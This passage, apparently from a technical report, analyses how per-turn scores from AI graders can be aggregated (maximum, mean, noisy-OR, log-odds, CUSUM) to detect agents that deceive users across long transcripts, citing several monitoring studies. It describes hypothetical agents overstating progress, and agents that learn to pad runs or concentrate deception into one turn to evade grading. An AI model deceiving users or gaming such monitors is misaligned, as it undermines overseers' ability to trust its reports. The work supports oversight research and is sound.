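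The next table applies the rules to the 20-turn migration run (eight turns at 0.5, twelve at 0, cut-off 0.7) and to three variations on it. The recency weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. Each range starts with the result when all the bad turns come first and ends with the result when they all come last.

| Rule | Migration run | With 20 more accurate turns | With 8 more overstatements | 20 turns, one flagrant lie (1.0) |
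|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Recency-weighted mean | 0.16–0.24 | 0.07–0.13 | 0.24–0.33 | 0.03–0.07 |

The maximum reflects the lie but is the same for one mild overstatement as for sixteen. The mean rises with repetition, but it is only a quarter as high for the transcript with the lie as for the original migration run. An evaluator who set the transcript cut-off for the mean at 0.05 to catch the lie would also catch any 20-turn run with two mild overstatements. Harmless turns lower the mean and the share of turns flagged but don't change the maximum or the count. The minimum is useless on a harm scale because a single harmless turn brings it to 0.

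Counting rules miss the mild pattern because no turn reaches 0.7. The evaluator could lower the cut-off to 0.5, which gives eight flags, but each overstatement scores exactly 0.5 and so would be flagged in only half of readings. Summing the scores would avoid both the dilution that comes from averaging and the loss of detail that comes from counting, but the sum grows with transcript length if ordinary turns score slightly above zero. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes the sum and the mean as the typical ways to combine step scores for data-analysis agents. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents that operate computers, uses the mean so that an agent earns nothing extra for taking more steps.

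The mean can work well when the conduct being judged runs through a whole conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange with a chatbot separately, and the averages closely tracked scores for full conversations. This supports using the mean to measure a chatbot's general manner, but it is weaker support for using it to find one serious lie in a long agent run.

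Recency weighting gives later turns more weight, so the verdict depends on their order. It suits a user who relies mostly on the final report. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) tested such weights on web agents by comparing quality scores with experts' rankings. The correlation was 0.71 with equal weights, 0.79 when the last step counted about 1.6 times as much as the first, and 0.72 when it counted about 7.4 times as much. The last steps of a web task show whether the agent finished it, so the gain may not carry over to deception, which can cause harm early in a transcript.

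### False flags add up with length

Under "any flag", every additional turn is another chance for a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags each acceptable turn with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance that a clean transcript gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If an evaluator falsely flags 2% of clean turns and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a clean 50-turn transcript is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, the evaluator needs a per-turn false-flag rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.1%.

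| Turns | Clean transcripts flagged, at 2% per turn | Per-turn rate that keeps this to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.05% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.03% |

An agent that takes smaller steps would therefore look more dishonest under this rule, even if it never misled anyone.

Lowering the false-flag rate also makes the grader miss more turns that it should flag. In the noise model from earlier, going from 2% to 0.1% means raising the cut-off by about one standard deviation of the noise, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 if the standard deviation is 0.1. The grader then flags a turn with a typical score of 0.8 in only 50% of readings, down from 84%.

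Requiring several flags helps less than it appears to. With the same 2% false-flag rate, a rule of at least three flags gives an adverse verdict to 8% of clean 50-turn transcripts and 76% of clean 200-turn ones. A rule based on the share of flagged turns is instead more likely to misjudge short transcripts. If the verdict is adverse when at least 10% of turns are flagged, one mistaken flag is enough in a clean 10-turn transcript, which happens 18% of the time. A clean 50-turn transcript needs five mistaken flags, which happens 0.3% of the time.

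AI graders that look for an agent's first mistake show some evidence of the same effect. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests judges on the steps of tool-using agents, accuracy at finding the first error fell more than accuracy on single steps in the longest quarter of runs. To find the first error, a judge has to pass every earlier step and then flag the right one. If it's right about each step 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it finds a first error at step 5 in 77% of cases and one at step 20 in 36%.

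Fixing the number of turns is one way to make agents comparable. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models to stay safe over long dialogues, reports the estimated share of dialogues with no failure up to turn 10. This applies the "any flag" rule but gives each model the same number of turns in which to fail. The paper also reports pass rates based on average scores. Looser pass marks raised every model's pass rate but didn't change the ranking.

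### Dependence between turns changes the figures

The 64% figure assumes that false flags are independent, but in real transcripts mistakes often cluster. A grader who misreads a tool result at turn 4 may flag every later turn that mentions it, and a judge that gives one high score may anchor on it and give more.

In each row below, a grader wrongly flags 2% of all turns in clean 50-turn transcripts. Only the distribution of the mistakes differs.

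| Distribution of false flags | Transcripts with at least one | Transcripts with at least four |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% on every turn | 64% | 1.8% |
| 4% on every turn in half of the transcripts, none in the rest | 44% | 7.0% |
| Every turn in 2% of the transcripts, none in the rest | 2% | 2% |
| Exactly one turn in every transcript | 100% | 0% |

Clustering makes an "any flag" rule safer than the formula predicts, because more of the mistaken flags fall on transcripts that already have one. For the same reason, it can make a rule of at least four flags riskier. An evaluator who requires more flags to guard against stray ones may be wrongly assuming that the grader's mistakes are independent.

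The last row can occur in practice. If an evaluator asks a judge to pick the worst turn of each 50-turn transcript and counts that turn as flagged, only 2% of turns are flagged but every transcript gets an adverse verdict. The per-turn rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator has to grade whole transcripts known to be clean and count how many get an adverse verdict.

### Regrading the migration run

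The recorded maximum (0.5) and mean (0.2) are both below 0.7, so the migration run passes under either rule. Suppose the grader scores the run again, and each of the eight borderline turns independently has a 20% chance of a flag, which corresponds to a high noise level of about 0.24. The chance that none of the eight is flagged is 0.8⁸, or 17%, so the "any flag" rule gives an adverse verdict 83% of the time.

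Taking the maximum does no better, because with the same cut-off it is the same rule. The run passed the first time only because none of the eight readings happened to be high. The highest of several noisy readings also tends to lie above the typical score. With noise of 0.1, the highest of eight readings of a turn with a typical score of 0.5 averages 0.64, and the highest of 32 averages 0.71.

A higher count changes how often the verdict is adverse, and also how often two regradings disagree:

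| Flags required | Adverse verdict | Two regradings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 28% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 4 | 6% | 11% |

For this run, raising the cut-off from one flag to two produces the least stable verdict possible, even though it seems cautious. Transcripts can be borderline under a cut-off on the count, just as turns are under a cut-off on scores.

Averaging several gradings of each turn before taking the maximum works better. Four gradings per turn cut the chance of an adverse verdict from 83% to about 31%, and sixteen cut it to about 0.3%. The mean doesn't require repeated grading here, because its noise over 20 turns is only about 0.05. But the averaging across turns that reduces this noise also hides a single grave turn.

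### Peak plus accumulation

In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) proposes a rule that responds to both a grave turn and a persistent pattern. Corll built it for a filter that sits between an application and a language model and blocks suspicious conversations. The filter can't call another model, so it checks each user or tool message against lists of suspicious phrases. Each category of phrase has a weight, and a message's score is the total weight of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

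Corll first proves that an average can't serve this purpose with a cut-off of 0.7. If every turn scores *s*, the weighted average is Σ*w*ₜ*s* / Σ*w*ₜ = *s*, whatever the weights and however long the conversation. If the scores differ, replacing each one with the highest can only raise the total, so

Σ*w*ₜ*x*ₜ / Σ*w*ₜ ≤ the highest *x*ₜ

A weighted average of the turns can't reach the cut-off if no single turn does. Of nine attack conversations that Corll wrote by hand, five scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a recency-weighted mean, and the filter would have let them through.

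The proof is correct, but it doesn't support Corll's conclusion that averages are unsuitable in general, because an evaluator can give the average its own lower cut-off. Corll also says that a persistent 20-turn attack gets the same average as a single suspicious turn, which is true only if that turn is the whole conversation. In a 20-turn conversation that is otherwise clean, one turn scored 0.5 brings the recency-weighted mean to at most 0.03. The stronger objection to a lower cut-off is that a long harmless stretch can dilute the average of a persistent pattern below any fixed value.

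Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + bonuses

The peak is the highest turn score. The match ratio is the share of turns that score above zero, and the third term counts the different categories that appear, with no deduction if none appear. The filter adds 0.2 when scores rise over at least three turns in a row and 0.7 when a user keeps sending nearly the same message. It caps the total at 1 and blocks the conversation at 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 in a single category get a total of 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, compared with a weighted average of 0.5.

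For the migration run, treating all overstatements as one category, the result is 0.5 + 0.45 × 8/20 = 0.68, just below the cut-off. With nine overstatements in 20 turns it is 0.7025, just above. The rule does what the maximum can't and lets repetition change the verdict, but it still has a sharp edge, and other things can push a run across it:

| Change to the migration run | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
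| Two fewer accurate turns | 0.70 |
| Twenty more accurate turns | 0.59 |
| The rubric treats "checked" and "almost finished" as separate categories | 0.83 |
| The grader gives the accurate turns 0.05 instead of 0 | 0.95 |

Harmless turns still dilute the score, though never below the peak. The last two rows matter more for transcript grading. If one rubric category is split into two, a clean verdict can become adverse even though the conduct is the same. Because any score above zero counts fully towards the match ratio, the rule also needs a grader that gives exact zeros. Phrase matching does that, but an AI judge that gives small scores instead of zeros would push almost any run with one mild overstatement over the cut-off. Evaluators who use this formula should count only turns above some minimum score.

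Corll tested the rule on 10,654 conversations, of which 588 were attacks. It caught 534 of the attacks (90.8%) and wrongly blocked 121 of the 10,066 benign conversations (1.2%). Attacks therefore made up 81.5% of the blocked conversations. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack, the same error rates would lower that share to about 7%.

The result is very sensitive to the weight on the match ratio, which Corll calls ρ. Raising ρ from 0.375 to 0.400 increased the share of attacks caught from 77.4% to 89.8%, while false alarms rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Two of the phrase categories have a weight of 0.3, so a conversation that matches one of them on every turn scores 0.3 + ρ. That score is 0.675 at the lower setting and exactly 0.700 at the higher one, which moved all of these conversations across the cut-off at once. Corll set ρ to 0.45 to leave a margin. A grader that uses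 only a few values, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, would cause the same kind of sudden jump in any rule that adds up scores.

The data make these figures a limited guide to real use. The benign conversations are mostly real ones with ChatGPT, but Corll assembled almost all the attacks from sentences in single prompts. Many of these attacks match on every turn or match several categories together, which are patterns the formula scores highly. It is also unclear how separate the tuning and the test were. Corll says the final figures come from a 20% holdout not used for tuning, but the datasets listed add up to exactly 10,654 conversations, the size of the supposed holdout, and the chart of the tuning results gives the same counts.

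Neither the new rule nor the weighted average detected any of the harmful conversations in two other collections, where those conversations used innocuous wording. A transcript whose turns all score zero also scores zero under every rule in this section. Detecting such conversations, like detecting the five lookups about one woman, requires scoring each turn in light of earlier ones.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that session length can distort tests of aggregation rules. In CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 sessions, every positive session has three user turns and every negative one has a single turn, so a program that only counts turns classifies them all correctly. Any rule whose score grows with length would appear to work very well on that data. Their own benchmark uses eight user turns in both harmful and harmless sessions.

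### The best rule depends on what a step score means

Process reward models are AI models that score each step of a piece of reasoning, such as a maths solution. Their developers have compared rules for combining the same step scores, usually by generating several solutions, picking the one with the highest combined score under each rule, and checking its answer. Higher scores mean better steps, so the lowest step score corresponds to the highest score on a harm scale.

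*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on two kinds of data. In one, people or an AI judge marked whether each step was correct. In the other, each step was scored by Monte Carlo estimation, in which a language model finishes the solution eight times from that step and the score is the share of right answers. The Monte Carlo score forecasts how the solution will end, while the correctness marks describe the step itself.

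For choosing among eight solutions, the product or minimum of the step scores worked better with models trained on marked steps, while the last score worked significantly better with models trained on Monte Carlo estimates. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain that the Monte Carlo models' scores are forecasts that depend on one another, so they shouldn't be multiplied, and that the final forecast already takes the whole solution into account.

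Suppose three steps score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. If each score is the independent chance that its step is correct, the chance that all three steps are correct is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 32%. If each score is a forecast of whether the finished solution will be correct, the early 0.6s may only mean that the problem looked hard at that point, and the best estimate is the last score, 0.9.

A transcript grader can update one running score or score each turn separately. Suppose a judge keeps a running estimate of the probability that the agent is deceiving its user. The estimate reaches 0.75 at turn 9, then falls to 0.1 by turn 20 because a tool result explains an apparent contradiction. The last score is the better choice here, because the maximum would label the agent deceptive based on an estimate the judge has since revised. If the scores are severities of separate turns, the maximum makes more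 sense, because the last score describes only turn 20. If they are separate probabilities, the evaluator needs a rule that accumulates evidence across turns.

Practice doesn't always follow this logic. *SCAN* (2025) trains its model on Monte Carlo estimates but uses the minimum in its main experiments, although a version that also let solutions vote for their answers did better. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, also train on Monte Carlo data. They compared four rules but not the last score. Averaged over all their combinations of models and maths benchmarks, the accuracies were:

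| Rule for quality scores | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean | 47.5% |
| Minimum (worst step) | 47.3% |
| Product | 47.0% |
| Maximum (best step) | 45.9% |

The mean did slightly better, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues kept the minimum, reasoning that one wrong step invalidates a proof. That choice is reasonable because the difference was small. The comparison also measured only whether the final answer was right, and a solution can reach the right answer through a flawed step.

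A worst-step rule can also become a last-step rule without anyone noticing. In four of the models that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so the models were largely judging the answer. Evaluators of agents can check for this by recording which turn had the worst score. If it's nearly always the final report, reading the other turns may add little.

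The choice matters more when the score is used to train a model. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, trained models on medical questions with a reward that combined the scores of their reasoning steps. When the reward was the mean, a model could raise it by adding easy, sound steps around a flawed one, and the reward rose towards its maximum while answer accuracy fell. Accuracy rose when the reward was the minimum, which improves only if the weakest step does. Training an agent to lower its average harm score could similarly teach it to pad its runs with accurate but trivial reports.

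For safety, Ding recommends taking the minimum score on tasks "where any step failure is disqualifying". On a harm scale, where higher scores are worse, this means taking the maximum. Ding bases this recommendation on the purpose of the verdict. The main comparisons with human rankings give figures for the weighted mean and the geometric mean, but not for the minimum.

A very low score lowers the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, more than it lowers the average. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which scores reasoning about images, uses the geometric mean for this reason. But the effect weakens as the number of scores grows. If one step scores 0.01 and the rest score 1, the geometric mean is 0.79 over 20 steps and 0.98 over 200.

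Ding also shows how an average can hide a failure on one criterion. An agent that scores 5 out of 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning gets a weighted total of 3.8 and passes a threshold of 3.5. Ding's remedy is a separate threshold for each criterion. But each criterion's score is still an average over steps by default, so one grave step can have little effect on the score when a run has many steps.

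An evaluator can instead use one condition for grave turns and another for repeated mild ones. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents in long conversations, does this. A model extracts the evidence, and fixed rules combine it using thresholds and vetoes. A veto is a condition that fails the agent regardless of everything else.

An evaluator could give the migration run an adverse verdict if any turn scores 0.9 or higher, or if at least four turns score 0.4 or higher. With noise of 0.1, a mild turn at 0.5 would almost never score 0.9, and an accurate turn at 0 would almost never score 0.4. Regrading the run would produce an adverse verdict more than 99% of the time. In a run with one flagrant lie at 1.0, that turn would be enough for an adverse verdict in 84% of single readings. A fixed count of four suits an evaluator who cares how many misleading reports the user reads. An evaluator who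 cares how often the agent misleads would have to raise the count for longer runs.

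## Adding up evidence across turns

A grader often only suspects that a turn is harmful or deceptive, but an evaluator who counts flags treats each one as certain. Whether many suspicions justify a strong verdict depends on what the verdict claims. "At least one turn was harmful or deceptive" and "the agent kept up the same deception throughout" need different calculations, and the same transcript can strongly support one claim and barely support the other.

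### Did at least one turn cross the line?

Let *p*ₜ be the probability that turn *t* crossed the line. If the turns are independent, the chance that none of them did is the product of all the (1 − *p*ₜ), so the chance that at least one did is

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ₜ)

Statisticians call this the noisy-OR. The false-flag calculation for the "any flag" rule used the same formula, with a fixed error rate in place of *p*ₜ. Eight independent turns at 0.5 each give 1 − 0.5⁸, or about 0.996.

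The formula works only with probabilities, and a severity score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of a serious lie. Putting the migration run's eight severity scores into the formula would give a 99.6% chance of a serious lie, even though the grader never suspected one. If the grader thought each report had a 1% chance of being a serious lie, the correct figure would be 7.7%. An evaluator who has only severity scores must first use labelled examples to convert them into probabilities.

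Even real probabilities combine differently depending on where the doubt comes from. Suppose the agent writes eight reports that the database is intact, and a warning at turn 2 contradicts them all. The transcript leaves a 50% chance that the agent never read the warning. If it did read the warning, all eight reports are deceptive; otherwise, none are. Each report has a 0.5 probability of being deceptive, and the probability that at least one is deceptive is also 0.5, no higher than for a single report.

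Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the same point about an agent's confidence in its own steps. In their example, two steps both succeed if the same coin flip lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is correct for each step, and the chance that both succeed is also 0.5, but multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the product is still 0.25, but the chance that both succeed is zero.

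For two turns, their formula gives the chance that neither crossed the line as

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With both turns at 0.5, the chance that at least one crossed the line is 0.75 if they are independent, 0.5 if they always match and 1 if they never do.

With more than two turns, the correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine the chance that at least one turn is bad. Suppose each of eight turns has a 0.5 probability of being bad, and the correlation between any two is 0.3. If there is a 30% chance that one shared doubt decides all eight turns, and they are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one bad turn is 0.85. If each turn instead has a separate 55% chance of following the shared doubt, the correlation is still about 0.3, but the chance of at least one bad turn rises to 0.94.

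Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the independent product's error. In a typical 20-step case, this limit becomes uninformative once the correlation between a step's success and a clean record up to that point reaches about 0.13. A small amount of dependence therefore makes the noisy-OR untrustworthy over a long run.

The formula is exact, however the turns depend on each other, if *p*ₜ is the probability that turn *t* crossed the line given that no earlier turn did. In the warning example, the first report gets 0.5 and the other seven get 0, because if the first report was honest, the agent never read the warning. Rubric writers can ask the grader for this probability directly, but the grader must then assume that all earlier turns were honest, even when there is good evidence that some were not.

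### Setting a threshold on whole runs

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) keeps the simple formula but does not treat its result as a probability. The method gives each step of an agent's run a risk score from 0 to 1 and combines the scores with the noisy-OR. It accepts the run if the combined score is at or below a threshold, and intervenes otherwise. Opoku and Banahene choose the threshold using past runs whose outcomes are known. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the method compares only whole runs.

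For yes-or-no outcomes, the rule is to take the highest threshold at which

(1 + failed runs accepted) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of past runs and α is the risk the evaluator will tolerate. With 199 past runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most nine failed runs. The guarantee holds on average if new runs come from the same mix as the old ones. In Opoku and Banahene's tests, which included synthetic failures and question-answering tasks, the risk stayed below the target.

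The guarantee limits bad accepted runs as a share of all runs, so the share of bad runs among those accepted can be higher. If the threshold accepts only a fifth of runs, a 5% limit allows a quarter of the accepted runs to be bad.

A change in run length can also break the guarantee. If a judge gives every harmless turn a score of 0.05, a clean 20-turn run gets a noisy-OR score of 0.64 and a clean 100-turn run gets 0.99. A threshold chosen on short runs would reject nearly all the long ones. Opoku and Banahene show that the noisy-OR score always lies between the highest step score and the sum of the step scores, but these bounds can be far apart on long runs.

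### Did the agent follow one deceptive course?

The noisy-OR can't show whether the turns belong to a single pattern. To judge that, the evaluator updates the odds between two explanations of the whole run, that the agent was honest and that it was deceiving the user throughout.

Suppose one run in ten is deceptive throughout, so the odds start at 1 to 9. After reading one ambiguous report on its own, the grader puts the probability at 0.5, which is odds of 1 to 1. The report has multiplied the odds by 9. This factor is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the report is from a deceptive agent than from an honest one. Evidence combines by multiplication, or by addition after taking logarithms:

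log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log LRₜ

A second, independent report with the same likelihood ratio raises the odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. A third raises them to 81 to 1, or 0.988.

Adding the probabilities would give 1.0 after two reports and 1.5 after three, which is impossible. A less obvious mistake is to multiply the odds from each separate reading as if they were likelihood ratios. Each single-turn probability already includes the prior, so this counts the prior once per turn. Suppose the prior probability of deception is 0.1 and eight independent turns each give 0.2 when read alone. Each turn is then evidence of deception, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and together they raise the probability to 0.986. Multiplying the eight posterior odds of 1 to 4 would instead give about 0.002%, leading a judge to conclude confidently that the agent is honest.

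To avoid this error, the evaluator divides each turn's posterior odds by the prior odds before combining them. That works only if the grader judged each turn separately, since otherwise early turns count more than once.

The second report raises the probability to 0.9 only if the two reports are independent both among honest agents and among deceptive ones. If both reports are based on the same ambiguous log file, the second has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

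With this calculation, evidence of honesty can lower the odds of deception. Suppose those odds have reached 9 to 1 and the agent then volunteers that two tables failed to copy. If an honest agent is three times as likely as a deceptive one to do this, the odds fall to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The noisy-OR would not fall, because another turn can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

Accurate turns, however, can cancel much of the evidence of deception. Suppose a deceptive agent overstates its progress on 40% of turns, while an honest agent does so by accident on 5%. Each overstatement then has a likelihood ratio of 8, and each accurate turn has a ratio of 0.60/0.95, or 0.63. If the prior probability of deception is 0.1 and turns are independent, eight overstatements and twelve accurate turns raise it above 99.9%. Adding 20 more accurate turns lowers it to 43%.

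Whether that fall is justified depends on the extra turns. If the agent had 20 more setbacks and reported each one truthfully, those reports are good evidence of honesty. If it merely split the same work into smaller steps, even a deceptive agent would have had nothing to lie about in the extra turns, so their likelihood ratio should be 1. The evaluator should count an accurate turn in the agent's favour only where the agent had something to hide.

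### How many turns' worth of evidence?

Part of the doubt about one turn usually applies to the others too. Kohli's formula for independent votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), also works for turns, with *r* as the correlation between any two turns. It gives the number of independent turns whose average would be as reliable as the average of these *n*. For example, twenty turns at *r* = 0.3 are equivalent to 20/6.7, or about three, independent turns.

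| Turns | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

As with extra judges, a longer transcript soon stops helping.

To use this in log-odds updating, the evaluator divides the summed log likelihood ratios by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Eight independent turns, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise a prior of 0.1 to 0.9999998. The same turns would raise it to 0.97 if their correlation were 0.3, and to 0.5 if it were 1. The correction is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread and correlation in honest and deceptive runs. Otherwise it is approximate, but much better than assuming independence.

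The evaluator should measure *r* separately for honest runs and deceptive runs. Pooling the two would also make scores on different turns rise together because only some agents are deceptive, and correcting for that would discard the signal the grader is looking for.

The formula also assumes that all pairs of turns are equally correlated, however far apart they are. That suits a misread instruction at turn 1 that affects every later turn, but many doubts fade as the transcript goes on. If the correlation is 0.3 between neighbouring turns and is multiplied by 0.3 for each further turn of distance, 20 turns count as about 11 independent turns.

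### CUSUM: evidence that starts partway through

An agent may be honest for 100 turns and then start to deceive. Summing the evidence over the whole run would let the honest turns offset the later evidence of deception. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. E. S. Page proposed the test in 1954 for continuous inspection.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use CUSUM to detect users who lead a chatbot towards harmful content over several turns. Their system reads the chatbot's internal activations before each reply and gives the turn a risk score *r*ₜ from 0 to 1. It then calculates

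*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + log(*r*ₜ / (1 − *r*ₜ)) − κ)

The baseline κ is the average log-odds in benign conversations, so a turn adds to the total only if it is riskier than an average benign turn. If the total would fall below zero, it resets to zero. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a set level, *A*.

In this invented example, the baseline is −2, which corresponds to a risk score of about 0.12, and the alarm level is 4.

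| Turn | Risk score | Log-odds | After subtracting the baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.20 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.85 | +1.15 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.62 | +1.38 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −2.44 | −0.44 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.41 | +1.59 | 3.69 |
| 6 | 0.45 | −0.20 | +1.80 | 5.49 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds although no turn scored above 0.45. The last reset also suggests where the pattern began, here at turn 2.

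SafeDream has a grey zone below the alarm level, say from 2 to 4 in this example. When the total is in this zone, a small model simulates eight continuations of the conversation with an attacker and eight with a benign user, each three turns long. If the attacks push the total much higher than the benign continuations do, the alarm sounds early. In the example, that could happen as soon as turn 3.

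Yan and colleagues measured how many turns before the chatbot's first harmful reply the alarm sounded. The average was 1.11 turns on their main benchmark, XGuard-Train, and 1.20 and 1.06 on two others, with false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed on XGuard-Train:

| Version | Turns of warning | Attacks caught | False alarms |
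|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without simulated futures | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |
| Simulating attacks only | 1.01 | 86.2% | 25.6% |

CUSUM nearly halved the false alarms, but the system caught fewer attacks and caught them later. The last row matters for graders because asking only how bad a borderline run could become, without asking how an innocent run would look, more than tripled the false alarms.

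Whether the warning comes early depends on what counts as harmful. Yan and colleagues date the harm from the first reply that at least two of three classifiers flag. If one classifier is enough, the warning comes 1.53 turns too late on average. The false-alarm rate may also be an underestimate, because GPT-4o wrote the benign conversations and Yan and colleagues regenerated any that a classifier flagged. That filter would remove many of the borderline conversations most likely to cause false alarms.

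The system needs access to the chatbot's activations, and Yan and colleagues tested it on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The CUSUM step would work with any per-turn score, including a judge's, but these error rates may not carry over to deception by agents.

### A slightly wrong baseline over 200 turns

Conversations in XGuard-Train average about five turns, while an agent transcript may have 200. Suppose the baseline is −2, but harmless turns in a new set of transcripts average −1.95 because their typical risk score is 0.125 instead of 0.119. Each harmless turn then adds 0.05 to the total. Ignoring noise, the total is only 0.25 after five turns, but it reaches the alarm level of 4 at turn 80 and 10 at turn 200. A baseline that is too high by the same amount removes 0.05 of real evidence per turn and can hide a weak but persistent pattern.

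Even with a perfectly accurate baseline, the total tends to climb over a long run of harmless turns, because scores vary and the reset discards unusually low stretches but keeps high ones. Quality engineers therefore usually set the baseline somewhat above the benign average. The next table shows the approximate chance of a false alarm in 200 harmless turns, if log-odds vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 1.

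| Baseline | Alarm level 4 | Alarm level 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benign average | Over 99% | 98% |
| 0.4 above it | 67% | 14% |
| 0.5 above it | 45% | 5% |

An evaluator who sets a target 0.5 above the average and an alarm level of 6.4 expects false alarms in 5% of clean runs. An error of 0.1 in the baseline nearly triples that rate.

SafeDream's baseline corresponds to the first row, which is tolerable only for short conversations. If its false alarms came at a constant rate per turn, the chance of at least one would rise from 7.9% over five turns to 96% over 200. Yan and colleagues cite a proof that CUSUM detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The proof applies when each turn adds its true log likelihood ratio and the turns are independent, but a judge's risk scores are unlikely to meet either condition.

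### Convicting for an unspecified offence

Legal scholars have debated whether several uncertain charges should add up to one conviction. Harel and Porat, in *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases*, describe a defendant charged with pickpocketing and rape at different times and places. The probability of guilt is 0.9 on each charge, and conviction requires 0.95. Courts would acquit on both charges, although the probability that the defendant committed at least one of the offences is 0.99. They would convict someone who faced a single charge with a 0.95 probability of guilt.

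Harel and Porat propose that, under strict conditions, courts should convict such a defendant of one unspecified offence and impose the penalty for the less severe one. They argue that this would deter crime better, make enforcement more efficient and reduce errors. An earlier version, *Aggregating Probabilities across Offences in Criminal Law* (2008), uses an example of four charges at 90%, which leave a 0.01% chance that the defendant is innocent of everything. Aggregation can also help defendants. If two independent charges each reach 95%, the probability of guilt on both is about 90%, so the court would convict on one charge instead of two.

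Harel and Porat's figures come from the noisy-OR, so they assume the charges are independent. *On the Inadmissibility of the Aggregated Probabilities Principle* (2014) argues that treating dependence between offences correctly would make the principle impractical. For two charges at 0.9, a correlation above 0.44 brings the probability of at least one offence below 0.95. Charges that rely on the same witness could be that correlated. The objection is even stronger for transcripts, because turns in one run share an agent, a task and usually a grader, while Harel and Porat stipulate that their charges are unrelated.

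Harel and Porat set strict conditions to stop prosecutors from abusing the principle, and an obvious abuse would be to add weak charges. Evaluators can do the same by accident. If a grader scores one doubtful sentence at 0.3 on four overlapping parts of a rubric, the noisy-OR combines the scores into a probability of 0.76, even though all four reflect the same doubt. AgentDecept's rule of assigning only one type of deception to each misleading event would prevent this.

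*Statistical evidence and the problem of specification* points out that courts ask whether a defendant committed a specified act, rather than searching the defendant's conduct for some unspecified wrong. How much this objection matters for grading depends on what the verdict is for. A developer can't fix or dispute a finding that one of eight turns was deceptive if nobody knows which one. But the finding is a good reason to send the transcript to a human reviewer, and it is enough for estimating how many runs in a large set contain a deceptive turn.

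Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, object that the aggregation rule changes the evidence. In their model, a person has two chances to commit a crime, each with a different witness. Witnesses risk retaliation if they speak up, especially if the court acquits. When the penalty is large compared with the gain from crime, aggregation leads to conviction only if both witnesses accuse. The offender then commits at most one crime, so a witness who sees it expects the other to have seen nothing and becomes less willing to report it. This makes testimony less informative and raises the chance that at least one crime occurs. In some versions of the model, however, aggregation still minimises the expected number of crimes.

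Most of this doesn't apply to grading a saved transcript, because the agent's conduct is fixed and an AI grader doesn't face retaliation. It becomes relevant if developers train an agent on the verdicts. An agent that loses reward whenever several turns look suspicious might learn to put its whole deception into one turn.

The proposal to impose the lighter penalty is also useful for graders. Suppose a grader is 90% sure that turn 6 was a mild overstatement and 90% sure that turn 14 was a serious lie, and the evaluator requires 95% confidence to report a finding. If the doubts are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both judgments are wrong, so the evaluator can report with 99% confidence that the agent misled its user at least mildly. The evaluator can't report a serious lie, because the grader is only 90% sure of it.

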